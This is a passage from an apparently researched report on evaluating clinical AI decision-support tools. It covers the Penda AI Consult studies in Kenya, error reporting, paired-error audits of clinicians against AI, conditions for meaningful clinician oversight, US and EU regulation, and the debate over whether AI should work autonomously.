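In 547 visits (37%), the reviewers found a safety concern in the clinician's first notes, and in 115 (7.8%) they found a potentially harmful AI recommendation. The table shows what happened next. Its rows come from separate questions, so a visit can appear in more than one row.

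| Outcome | Visits |
|---|---|
| Risk in the first notes reduced after the AI's advice | 118 |
| Risk left in place although the AI had given helpful guidance | 362 |
| AI's harmful recommendation adopted in the final notes | 67 |
| AI's harmful recommendation not acted on | 48 |
| New risk that the clinician added independently of the AI | 13 |

Clinicians adopted 67 harmful recommendations, and 118 risks were reduced. Together, these counts suggest that the tool removed risk from the notes more often than it added it, while either count alone would give an evaluator a one-sided view of its safety. But the totals don't compare severity, and both include many partial changes. Clinicians fully adopted 25 of the harmful recommendations and partly adopted 42. Of the 118 reduced risks, 67 were eliminated and 51 were only partly reduced, although the paper's abstract describes all 118 as fully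 mitigated.

Clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations (67 of 115), but risk fell in only 22% of the visits whose first notes raised a concern (118 of 547). Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance than on helpful guidance, but this comparison may be unfair to the clinicians. When the researchers audited the 37 recommendations that reviewers had called major safety concerns, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. To "adopt" such a recommendation, the clinician only had to leave the notes alone, whereas helpful advice required a change. Clinicians made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of all visits, so some of the difference may come from inertia. Evaluators can separate inertia from acting on harmful advice by recording whether each harmful recommendation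 introduced a new error or repeated one already in the notes.

The 48 recommendations that clinicians did not act on aren't a reliable count of detected errors either, because a clinician who never read the advice would also have left the notes unchanged.

The reviewers' judgements add more uncertainty. Usually only one doctor reviewed each visit, and a second doctor checked a random 10%. One reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 visits with the same version of the tool and found no unsafe output. If the true rate were 7.8%, only about one in 3,000 audits of that size would find none, so chance can't explain the gap. But if Penda's team had counted only major concerns, which the larger review found in 2.5% of visits, it would have had about an 8% chance of finding none. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for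 calling an output unsafe.

A note also doesn't prove what happened to the patient. The patient may not have bought the drug in the plan, or the clinician may have told the patient something different. Notes don't show the clinician's thinking either. A clinician who added a diagnosis after reading the AI's advice may have been about to write it anyway. Penda's staff checked the patients' later records and safety reports for harm from the AI's bad advice and found none. But because clinicians adopted only 67 harmful recommendations, that result is still compatible with a serious-harm rate of up to about 4%.

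### Later studies of the same tool

In January 2025, Penda replaced this version with one that checks the notes automatically whenever the clinician finishes a section, without needing a click. It shows green for no concern, yellow for a moderate one and red for a serious one. A red alert opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. The studies of AI Consult therefore cover two rather different products, although the last three studies in this table all used GPT-4o.

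| Study | Version | Visits | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penda's internal audit | 1 | 100 | Notes before and after the advice |
| Record review | 1 | 1,469 | Notes before and after the advice |
| Penda and OpenAI study | 2 | 39,849 | Clinicians with and without the tool |
| Randomized trial | 2 | 9,347 analysed | Clinicians with and without the tool |

In the third study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), doctors who were not treating the patients rated the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Several of the paper's authors work for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, and others work for Penda.

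The size of these reductions depends on what counts as an error. By the paper's estimate, clinicians would have to use the tool in about 18 visits to prevent one diagnostic error and in about 14 to prevent one treatment error. Those figures imply that, without the tool, roughly a third of visits contained a diagnostic error and more than half contained a treatment error. Many of these errors must have been minor, because only 4.3% of the patients whose clinicians lacked the tool said in follow-up calls that they were not feeling better. Among patients whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% said so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

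The randomized trial followed between April and July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. They describe the tool as almost identical to the one in the Penda and OpenAI study. Researchers phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. They counted a treatment failure if, for example, the patient had returned with the same symptoms, the patient had needed emergency care, or the clinician had missed a diagnosis.

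Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for the clinician and the clinic, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Neither result shows a clear effect, and the two can point in opposite directions because the groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. At the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. If treatment failed more often there than elsewhere, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

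The notes did improve. Expert reviewers examined 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 70% higher when the clinician had the tool. These ratings may exaggerate the change in care, however, because clinicians could copy the AI's text into the record. The trial found no clear improvement in several specific decisions, such as whether patients with a fever received the right antibiotic treatment, though some of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients. Better decisions may also have little effect within two weeks on illnesses that usually clear up by themselves.

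The trial also gives some evidence of how clinicians responded to the second version's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 of them (4.2%) at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and did not follow it in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Since they judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, clinicians probably passed over good advice in most of these cases, as they often did with the first version.

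That 4.2% isn't comparable with the 7.8% from the record review, which covered all responses of a certain kind, not just red alerts. A review of red alerts also can't find visits in which the system showed green and missed a dangerous mistake.

### Could the trial have detected rare harm?

The researchers planned the trial to be large enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Hospitalizations and deaths were much rarer. Among the analysed patients, there were 14 in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool might have prevented most of them or nearly doubled them.

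If the tool caused one extra hospitalization or death for every 1,000 patients, the trial would have contained about five extra cases. Chance often produces a difference of that size between two groups with about 15 events each, so the trial would almost certainly have missed the harm. Penda's clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day, so using such a tool across the whole network would cause about one extra hospitalization or death a day.

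The trial's abstract describes the assistance as "safe", but its discussion section states that the trial was not powered to detect rare severe events and that finding no difference isn't evidence of equal safety. Two independent academics calculated that more than 100,000 patients might be needed to detect modest differences in such events, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial. They had also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment on arrival, for whom a wrong recommendation could be most dangerous. Two weeks of follow-up is too short to reveal errors such as a missed cancer.

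Independent experts reviewed all 33 serious events recorded during the study, including some outside the main analysis, and attributed none to the tool. Reviewing each case can reveal harms too rare to show up in the totals, but only if reviewers can reconstruct what the AI contributed.

### Tracing a single failure

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they review deaths and complications to learn from them without assigning blame. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose similar reviews for AI errors and near misses. The clinician who reports the case describes the patient, the input, the output, what a safe output would have been and what harm could have followed. Investigators then add details such as the model version and system logs.

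The team should save the evidence promptly, before discussing causes, because suppliers update these systems and a language model may give a different answer to the same question the next day. If the logs are missing, the review can still go ahead, but Mui and colleagues recommend recording the gap as a weakness that the hospital has to fix.

One of the paper's illustrative cases involves methotrexate, a drug for arthritis and other conditions that many patients take once a week. Taking the weekly dose every day can be fatal. In this case, the AI accepted a pill bottle's incorrect instruction to take the drug daily. The invented timeline below shows what a hospital would need to know about such an error.

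| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:02 | The system receives "methotrexate, daily" from an outside record | Input log |
| Monday 09:02 | It drafts a prescription for a daily dose | Output log, with the model version |
| Monday 09:05 | The doctor opens the draft; the source of the dose is hidden behind a link | Access log and a copy of the screen |
| Monday 09:06 | The doctor signs the prescription | Order record |
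| Tuesday 14:00 | A pharmacist notices the dose and calls the doctor | Safety report |
| Tuesday 14:10 | The doctor confirms that the patient has not taken any tablets | Call note |

The error lasted about 29 hours after the doctor signed, but the pharmacist found it within the correction window. Mui and colleagues' published intake form has no separate fields for these times. Hospitals that adopt it should add them, because without them nobody can tell how close an error came to causing harm. A report that said only "wrong dose, corrected" would also leave out the doctor's failure to notice the error and the hidden source that may have contributed to it.

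The reviewers then classify the case in four parts, which Mui and colleagues call the trigger, the mechanism, the clinical pathway and the corrective action. In the methotrexate case, the trigger was an incomplete medication history and the wrong label, and the mechanism was that the AI accepted that label. The clinical pathway was a dangerous drug recommendation. Corrective actions included an automatic check on how often the patient takes methotrexate and a pharmacist's review of high-risk refills. Someone has to take responsibility for each action and report back by a set date.

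Nobody has yet shown that these reviews reduce errors. Mui and colleagues applied the classification to five example cases, and two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications. But the reviewers' initials match those of two of the paper's authors, who would understand the categories alike. Hospital staff who had no part in writing the categories might agree less often.

### Why errors go unreported

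A hospital can only review a reported error if somebody noticed it. The number of reports is a product of three factors:

> reports = errors × share noticed × share of noticed errors that staff report

If a system makes 100 errors a month, and clinicians notice 60% of them and report a tenth of those, the hospital receives six reports. If the clinicians come to trust the system and notice only 30%, reports fall to three, and the system appears safer even though more of its errors go unnoticed.

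Clinicians may also notice an error and not report it, because filling in a form takes much longer than ignoring bad advice. Ordinary chatbot use offers a rough comparison. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used an AI model to label 100,000 conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. In 79% of the conversations it labelled as failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, though some of those users may have spotted the error and left. The share was about 50% among failures in which the user wrote more than once. The conversations were not clinical, so neither figure can serve as an estimate for hospitals, but both suggest that complaints are a poor measure of how often a system fails.

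Regulators' incident reports have the same weakness on a larger scale. Manufacturers of medical devices generally have to report deaths and serious injuries linked to their products. These reports can draw attention to a dangerous fault that no single hospital would recognise as a pattern. But they don't give an error rate, because they usually omit how often clinicians used the device. Missed diagnoses are also easy to leave out, since staff may blame the illness or a colleague rather than the software. Mui and colleagues add that ordinary safety reports aren't designed to record details such as the AI's input, output and version, so even a report that mentions the software may not show whether it caused the harm.

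Some clinical AI systems fall outside these arrangements. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was not within its remit, so a hospital or researcher who found no device reports of errors by that tool would learn nothing about its safety. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's own safety reports contained no case in which the second version's advice actively caused harm. That is reassuring about obvious injuries, but expert reviewers in the trial still found unsafe advice.

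Published research doesn't fill the gap. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for studies of clinical AI after development and found only 18 that met their criteria. Few of these monitored a system in live use, and radiology was over-represented. The researchers did not systematically search regulators' databases, so their review provides little information about incident reports and recalls.

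Because reports miss so many errors, surveillance also needs a regular random sample of cases, including those in which the AI system raised no concern and nobody complained. Comparing the errors found in the sample with those reported over the same period shows roughly what share of errors the reporting system finds.

### When the system or its patients change

An error rate applies to a particular version of a system. Penda designed AI Consult so that it could easily replace GPT-4o with a better model, but earlier safety results may no longer apply after the change. Even if the new version is equally accurate, it may fail on different cases. Suppose clinicians have learned to check the old version's advice for unnecessary antibiotics. If the new version rarely suggests them but misses more drug interactions, the clinicians may not notice the missed interactions because they are still checking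 for antibiotics.

Before switching versions, a hospital can run both on the same past cases and have clinicians examine every case in which the advice differs. It can then run the new version silently alongside the old one for a few weeks. Changes to instructions and thresholds need the same checks. Early in testing, for example, Penda's team found that the second version raised too many red alerts about incomplete patient histories, so they made the threshold more lenient. Such a change reduces false alarms but can hide real omissions.

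The patients and their data can change even if the software does not. In the kidney study, the shift in ages and image formats made a good model useless until the researchers corrected for it. Hospitals can monitor the inputs for such shifts every day without knowing any diagnoses. Confirming that the system now misses more patients takes much longer. Suppose a system's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, and the hospital sees 20 patients with the condition each month. Chance alone could easily move the monthly figure by 15 points in either direction, so it would take most of a year to establish the fall with reasonable confidence. Input checks can warn the hospital earlier, although not every change in the inputs makes the system less accurate.

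A successful system can also distort its own results. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes feedback loops, in which clinicians' responses to alerts change the data later used to evaluate the model. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would become seriously ill without treatment. If early treatment prevents the illness in 10 of them, only 20 alerts look correct in the records, and the PPV appears to fall from 30% to 20%. A model retrained on those records might then classify patients like those 10 as not at risk. To avoid this, evaluators need a comparison group whose clinicians did not see the alerts, or at least a record of which patients were treated because of an alert.

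### When clinicians' skills change

Clinicians who use AI every day may become worse at the tasks they give it. Much of the recent concern comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for growths that could turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. Agweyu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues that compared examinations done without AI at several centres before and after the centres began using it routinely. Detection was lower afterwards. The doctors may have become used to waiting for the marks and searched less actively without them.

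The study was observational, however, so the decline may have other causes. Once a centre has AI, the patients whom doctors examine without it may differ from those they examined before. Suppose doctors find growths in 40% of older patients and 20% of younger ones, and at first see equal numbers of each, so the overall rate is 30%. If they then start using AI for more of the older patients, so that only 30% of the examinations without AI involve older people, the rate without AI falls to 26% even though the doctors' skill hasn't changed. Researchers can adjust for age, but not for differences that nobody recorded. A heavier workload or a change of equipment at the same time could also lower detection.

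A randomized study could separate these explanations. Researchers would assign some doctors to use AI routinely for several months and others to work without it, then have both groups examine randomly assigned patients without AI. Repeating the test some weeks later would show whether any lost skill returned with practice.

AI feedback might also improve clinicians' skills. In the Penda and OpenAI study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response included a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had access to it. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid the mistakes. Part of the fall may have come from clinicians recording vital signs more often, since the tool raised a red alert when these were missing. This is a useful habit, but it doesn't show that the clinicians had become better at diagnosis. Penda was also still adjusting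 the tool during the first part of the study, which could have changed the number of alerts.

Any loss of skill would matter even when the AI is available, because a doctor who has become worse at finding growths unaided is also less likely to notice one that the AI has missed. More errors can then reach patients while the AI's accuracy stays the same, and a hospital that monitors only the AI won't notice. Regularly testing clinicians without AI on cases with known answers would reveal the decline in skill, provided the hospital had tested the same clinicians before it introduced the system.

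## Deciding whether clinician review is enough protection

Before a hospital adopts an AI system, someone has to decide whether clinician review will protect patients well enough. This depends on the AI's error rate, how often clinicians detect its errors, and which cases each of them gets wrong. A clinician who would have misjudged a case unaided is unlikely to catch the AI's error on it, and an AI that fails on the same cases as the clinicians can't correct their mistakes.

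### The paired-error audit

In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose that each hospital use a five-step paired-error audit to measure this overlap on its own cases before adopting a language model.

1. Collect cases and establish a reference standard for each.
2. Record the clinician's diagnosis and plan before the clinician sees any AI output.
3. Run the AI on the same information, keeping its version and settings fixed throughout the audit.
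4. Score both answers against the reference standard.
5. Sort every case into one of four groups: both right, AI-only error, clinician-only error or shared error.

A silent trial can supply the material, and the same steps would suit an image reader.

In an invented example by Amoei and colleagues, a hospital audits 1,000 cases. The clinician alone is wrong in 8.0% of them, the AI alone in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%.

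| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The 60 AI-only errors are mistakes that the AI could introduce into care, and the 80 clinician-only errors are mistakes that it could help to prevent. If clinicians and the AI made their errors independently, the share of cases that both got wrong would be the product of their error rates:

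> 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71%

That is about 7 cases in 1,000. The audit found 15, which is 2.1 times as many, so the hospital can't count on the AI as an independent check.

Some overlap in errors is normal because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a classic software engineering experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 cases are routine and 200 are complex, and that the errors are distributed as follows.

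| | Routine | Complex | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Clinician errors | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| AI errors | 35 | 40 | 75 |
| Shared errors expected | 2.2 | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| Shared errors found | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Ratio | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Within each type of case, clinicians' errors and the AI's errors are nearly independent. The overall ratio is high mainly because both struggle with complex cases. Evaluators should therefore report the four groups separately for each type of case, as Amoei and colleagues recommend.

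There is little evidence on how much the real errors of clinicians and AI systems overlap. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases, in which physicians' errors differed more from language models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another. This suggests that a clinician is a better check on a language model than another language model is. But Amoei and colleagues also cite a mammography study in which the lesions that radiologists found hard to diagnose were hard for the AI too.

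### How many cases the audit needs

The estimate of 1.5% is imprecise because it is based on only 15 shared errors, and its 95% confidence interval is 0.9% to 2.5%. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital could reject an AI whose rate of shared errors is more than 1.2 times what independence predicts. Here that limit would be about 0.86%, which is below the whole interval, so this AI fails the test.

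Passing is much harder for an AI, because the top of the interval has to be below 0.86%. An AI could pass an audit of 1,000 cases only if the audit found no more than two shared errors, but even an AI with perfectly independent errors would produce about seven. Amoei and colleagues calculate that such an AI would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could have experts judge 20,000 cases. If the interval includes the limit, Amoei and colleagues advise the hospital to judge more cases or restrict the AI's use.

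The ratio can also make a better system look worse. Suppose a new version of the AI makes 20 errors instead of 75, and shares 10 of them with the clinicians. If the AI's and clinicians' errors were independent, they would share about two, so the ratio rises from 2.1 to about 5, even though the new version makes fewer errors, both shared and unshared. A hospital that rejected systems because of a high ratio would reject the better version, so the number of shared errors, especially serious ones, is a safer basis for the decision. Estimating that number takes many cases too. If 1% of cases involve a serious error, an audit of 1,000 would find about ten, which Amoei and colleagues describe as enough to detect the problem but not to measure it precisely.

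The audit is still a proposal. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published these four groups from its own cases for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model.

### Estimating the errors that remain after review

In the audit, clinicians answer without the AI, so it can't show how they respond to its advice. A planted-error study can supply that information, or the hospital can repeat the audit with clinicians using the AI, as Amoei and colleagues recommend. The results then combine into an estimate:

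> errors after review = shared errors + AI-only errors that clinicians follow + clinician-only errors that they keep despite the AI's right advice

The estimate assumes that a clinician who rejects the AI's advice keeps their own answer, and that nobody corrects a shared error. The table applies the estimate to the example of 1,000 cases.

| How clinicians use the AI | AI-only errors followed | Own errors kept | Shared errors | Total |
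|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians work without it | 0 | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| The AI decides alone | 60 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| They follow 20% of its wrong advice and accept 80% of its corrections | 12 | 16 | 15 | 43 |
| They follow 35% and accept 64% | 21 | 29 | 15 | 65 |
| They follow 40% and accept 50% | 24 | 40 | 15 | 79 |
| They follow 70% and accept 40% | 42 | 48 | 15 | 105 |

The same AI and the same clinicians can together make fewer errors than either would alone, or more than either, depending on how well the clinicians distinguish good advice from bad. The 35% and 64% figures are the overall rates in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues. That study used multiple-choice questions, so a hospital can't assume its own staff would do as well.

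The hospital's clinicians would still make the 15 shared errors without the AI, so the AI doesn't cause the harm from them. Shared errors count against the AI mainly when it replaces another safeguard, such as the second radiologist who would otherwise have read the low-risk mammograms in the MASAI trial.

### Rules for the decision

Amoei and colleagues advise hospitals to set their limits before the audit, with a separate, stricter limit for errors that could cause serious harm. This stricter limit should apply to serious errors that nobody corrects within the correction window. The table shows which of four decisions follows from each possible result.

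| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| With the AI, clinicians leave fewer serious errors uncorrected than without it, and the number is within the limit | Use with ordinary review |
| This holds only for some types of case, and staff can recognise them in advance | Restrict to those cases |
| Clinicians follow too much wrong advice, but there is time for another opinion | Add a second clinician |
| The AI adds more serious errors than it prevents, or the number stays above the limit despite these measures | Do not use |

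A hospital shouldn't withhold an AI from complex cases merely because shared errors are common there. In the example, clinicians working without the AI make 45 errors on the 200 complex cases, and the AI gets 33 of those 45 cases right. It also makes 28 errors on complex cases that clinicians get right on their own. Restricting the AI makes sense if clinicians follow so many of those 28 errors that the harm outweighs the corrections.

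Amoei and colleagues recommend sending a case to an independent second clinician whenever the clinician and the AI disagree. In the example, that would be at least 140 cases in 1,000. If the second clinician were wrong in a quarter of those, 35 errors would remain, and the 15 shared errors would bring the total to 50. This safeguard only works if the first clinician answers before seeing the AI's advice. If clinicians saw the advice first and accepted 24 of the AI-only errors, those cases would not be sent to the second clinician because there would be no disagreement.

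These rules assume that the reference standard is independent of the clinicians in the audit. If it came from their own notes, any case where they and the AI gave the same wrong answer would count as correct for both. The rules also assume that clinicians will respond to the AI in practice as they did in the test, that the judges can agree on which errors are serious, and that the patients and the software stay the same. Amoei and colleagues recommend giving named staff the responsibility to order a new audit after any important version change and the power to pause the AI.

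The hospital must also keep checking whether clinicians are still independent of the AI. A model can become more accurate while its errors shift towards the cases that clinicians get wrong, or clinicians can start deferring to it. Amoei and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the four-way count on samples from routine practice. They advise against treating a high rate of agreement between clinicians and the AI as a success, because both may be wrong.

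### Conditions for effective review

None of these rules helps if clinicians can't properly review what the AI produces. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who name four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. A hospital can check whether its clinicians have all four before it launches a system.

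Clinicians need to know where this particular system fails. Doctors won't learn from a general course on AI that a collapsed-lung detector performs worst on patients without a chest drain. The hospital can check this knowledge by asking staff which patients the system is least reliable for and comparing their answers with its error table.

The staffing plan has to include time for review. If a proper check takes four minutes and a clinician receives 90 outputs in an eight-hour shift, checking them all takes six hours. The clinician will then skip most of the checks or neglect other patients. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the law professor W. Nicholson Price argues that most clinicians lack the time or the expertise to evaluate medical AI, and that smaller hospitals often have nobody else to do it. He recommends giving clinicians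 limited, clearly defined tasks in the review, with training and continuing support.

Clinicians may have formal authority to reject AI advice but face extra work and legal risk when they do. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's result could lead to unnecessary treatment, but a specialist who rejects it has to document and justify the decision not to do a biopsy, and may be liable if the AI turns out to be right. A hospital can reduce this imbalance by making it as quick to reject an output as to accept it, and by stating in writing that it will support clinicians who override the AI for sound reasons.

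Clinician review protects patients only if the error can be corrected within the correction window. Suppose an AI wrongly gives low priority to a patient with sepsis who needs antibiotics within three hours. The doctor sees the patient after two hours and takes 30 minutes to recognise the error and order the drug, and the nurse gives it 45 minutes later. The doctor had the knowledge and authority to correct the error, but the patient still got the drug 15 minutes too late. Where review and correction regularly take longer than the correction window, the hospital should judge the AI as if nobody reviewed its output.

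In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. They propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a record showing that a clinician opened and signed every output is not evidence of effective review.

### Regulation and reporting standards

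US law excludes some clinical software from the definition of a medical device if it meets all of four criteria, one of which is that clinicians can review its advice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out the criteria in its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or certain signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines.
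3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and doesn't issue a specific diagnosis or directive.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads medical images fails the first criterion, so it is a device however carefully clinicians check its output. FDA also holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for an independent review. An alarm that detects sepsis or stroke from a patient's record is therefore a device.

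FDA may or may not apply its device rules to software that advises on diagnosis or treatment from written records, as many language models do. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing, gives contrasting examples. FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that recommends a treatment pathway for chronic low back pain, if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It does intend to regulate software that does the same for acute back pain after an injury, when the patient may need immediate treatment. Similarly, it distinguishes a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack and similar events from one that predicts that risk for the next 24 hours.

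Two law firms have criticised this part of the guidance. Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single conference paper from 2004. Newer experiments with clinicians, such as those by Dratsch and colleagues and by Qazi and colleagues, support the general concern. But they didn't compare urgent decisions with unhurried ones, so they provide little evidence for FDA's more specific claim that urgency makes the bias worse.

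The fourth criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to enable, and the guidance doesn't set a minimum rate at which clinicians must detect errors. FDA says only that some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the criterion. So when software falls outside the definition of a device, a hospital can't assume that anyone has measured whether clinicians catch its errors.

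In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Developers must design them so that overseers can understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output and stop the system. Like the US guidance, the article sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage, and the later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

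Reporting standards, which list what a published study should include, don't fill this gap either. Researchers following DECIDE-AI (2022), a standard for early clinical studies of AI decision support, report how often users agreed with the system, when and why they departed from its advice, whether they changed their minds because of it, and what significant errors occurred. This is informative, but the standard doesn't require researchers to plant errors or to report separate rejection rates for right and wrong advice. STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy and focuses on the data, the AI test and its results, so a study can follow it without involving clinicians who use the AI. Amoei and colleagues know of no standard that requires researchers to report whether clinicians and the AI fail on the same cases.

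### Is clinician review an unreliable safeguard?

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in The BMJ (May 2026) that clinician review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They think it rests on the fragile assumption that clinicians can look after patients and also reliably detect the errors of complex AI systems. Abulibdeh and colleagues go further in a Lancet Viewpoint (June 2026), which Pakenham-Walsh (2026) summarises in *Who's really in the loop?*, and describe such review as mostly symbolic. They argue that clinicians work under too many constraints to question AI output properly, and that a single reviewer can't see some harms to particular groups of patients.

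The evidence supports critics' claim that clinician review is unreliable. Clinicians often accepted wrong advice they could have rejected in the planted-error experiments, and the record review in Kenya found that harmful AI advice often reached the final notes. Critics also argue convincingly that clinicians reviewing single cases can't see when errors are concentrated in one group of patients. For example, a doctor who sees one missed collapsed lung can't tell that the system repeatedly misses them in patients without drains.

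The claim that review is merely symbolic needs stronger evidence, because a safeguard can be unreliable and still prevent a lot of harm. The French pathologists, for example, caught most of the model's missed carcinomas. If clinicians stop half of an AI system's serious errors, removing their review would double the number that get through. To show that review has little value, critics would have to compare the same system with and without clinician review.

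Some of the remedies Abulibdeh and colleagues propose don't require removing the clinician. They want to treat the AI as one of several inputs to a clinical discussion, give communities the power to suspend harmful systems, and move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. Changing who is liable would give developers and hospitals more reason to prevent errors, but it wouldn't make errors easier for clinicians to detect.

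Gaube and colleagues argue for strengthening review with several layers of oversight. For instance, a radiologist might correct one AI-written report, while developers look for a decline in performance over many reports and a compliance officer can order retraining. This addresses the objection about groups, because people who look at many cases together can find patterns that no single reviewer would notice.

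Advocates of stronger review have to show that their measures help clinicians catch more errors without rejecting much more good advice or taking too long. Such evidence is scarce, and the June 2026 trial of warnings doesn't settle the question. Gaube and colleagues present a framework rather than an experiment, and acknowledge that effective human oversight may not be possible in some settings.

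### Could review make results worse?

In a JAMA essay of 14 August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and Khosla argue that clinician review may do more harm than good once AI alone consistently outperforms clinicians alone. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that they expect autonomous AI to be ready for some, and perhaps many, clinical tasks by 2030. The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians disagree and say that AI should support physicians' judgement, not replace it.

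The essay relies on two reviews of earlier research. One combined 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Adding AI improved results when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. The other review, of 52 clinical studies, found that physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone. Emanuel and colleagues say the likely reasons are that experts tend to distrust advice from algorithms, even when they know it is more accurate, and that physicians who rely on AI may lose skill.

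The invented audit shows how clinician review can add errors. If clinicians follow 40% of the AI's wrong advice and accept half of its corrections, they stop 36 of its errors but keep 40 of their own, so the total rises from the AI's 75 to 79. But if they follow only 20% and accept 80%, the total falls to 43, even though the AI is still more accurate than they are. Review is therefore not necessarily harmful when the AI is more accurate than clinicians. Emanuel and colleagues also have to show that clinicians would reject more good advice than bad on the task in question.

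The severity of errors also matters. Suppose that 6 of the 36 errors that clinicians stop would have caused serious harm, compared with 2 of the 40 that they keep. Review then leaves four more errors than autonomy would but four fewer serious ones, and most patients would prefer that. A study would therefore have to count serious harm separately to support autonomy.

The studies that the essay cites for AI's superiority are also weaker than they first appear.

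| Evidence | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AMIE, 159 simulated consultations | Physicians rated its history-taking favourably in 85% of cases, compared with 50% for physicians | Simulated patients |
| OpenAI's o3, 377 complex cases | Right diagnosis ranked first in 60%, compared with 15.9% for 20 physicians | The physicians saw only 302 of the cases |
| Microsoft's diagnostic system, 56 difficult cases | Right about four times as often as physicians | The physicians had no colleagues, textbooks or internet access |
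| Voice-based AI that adjusted insulin doses, a randomized trial | Patients reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 | The comparison was with standard care |

The insulin trial is the most relevant because it involved real patients and treatment decisions. But its comparison with standard care doesn't show whether having a physician review each dose would have improved or worsened the results. The studies of difficult cases mainly score the final diagnosis, and Chen and colleagues found that systems often made potentially unsafe decisions before reaching a correct diagnosis. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations and that language models can still behave unpredictably. Two of the four authors also have financial interests in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a company in this field, and Vinod Khosla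 has invested in it and in OpenAI.

The essay also makes a comparison with chess, where computers playing alone had overtaken the best human-computer teams by 2017. A chess program always has the position of every piece, but a clinical AI depends on what somebody has measured and recorded, and the clinician at the bedside may know something that isn't in the record.

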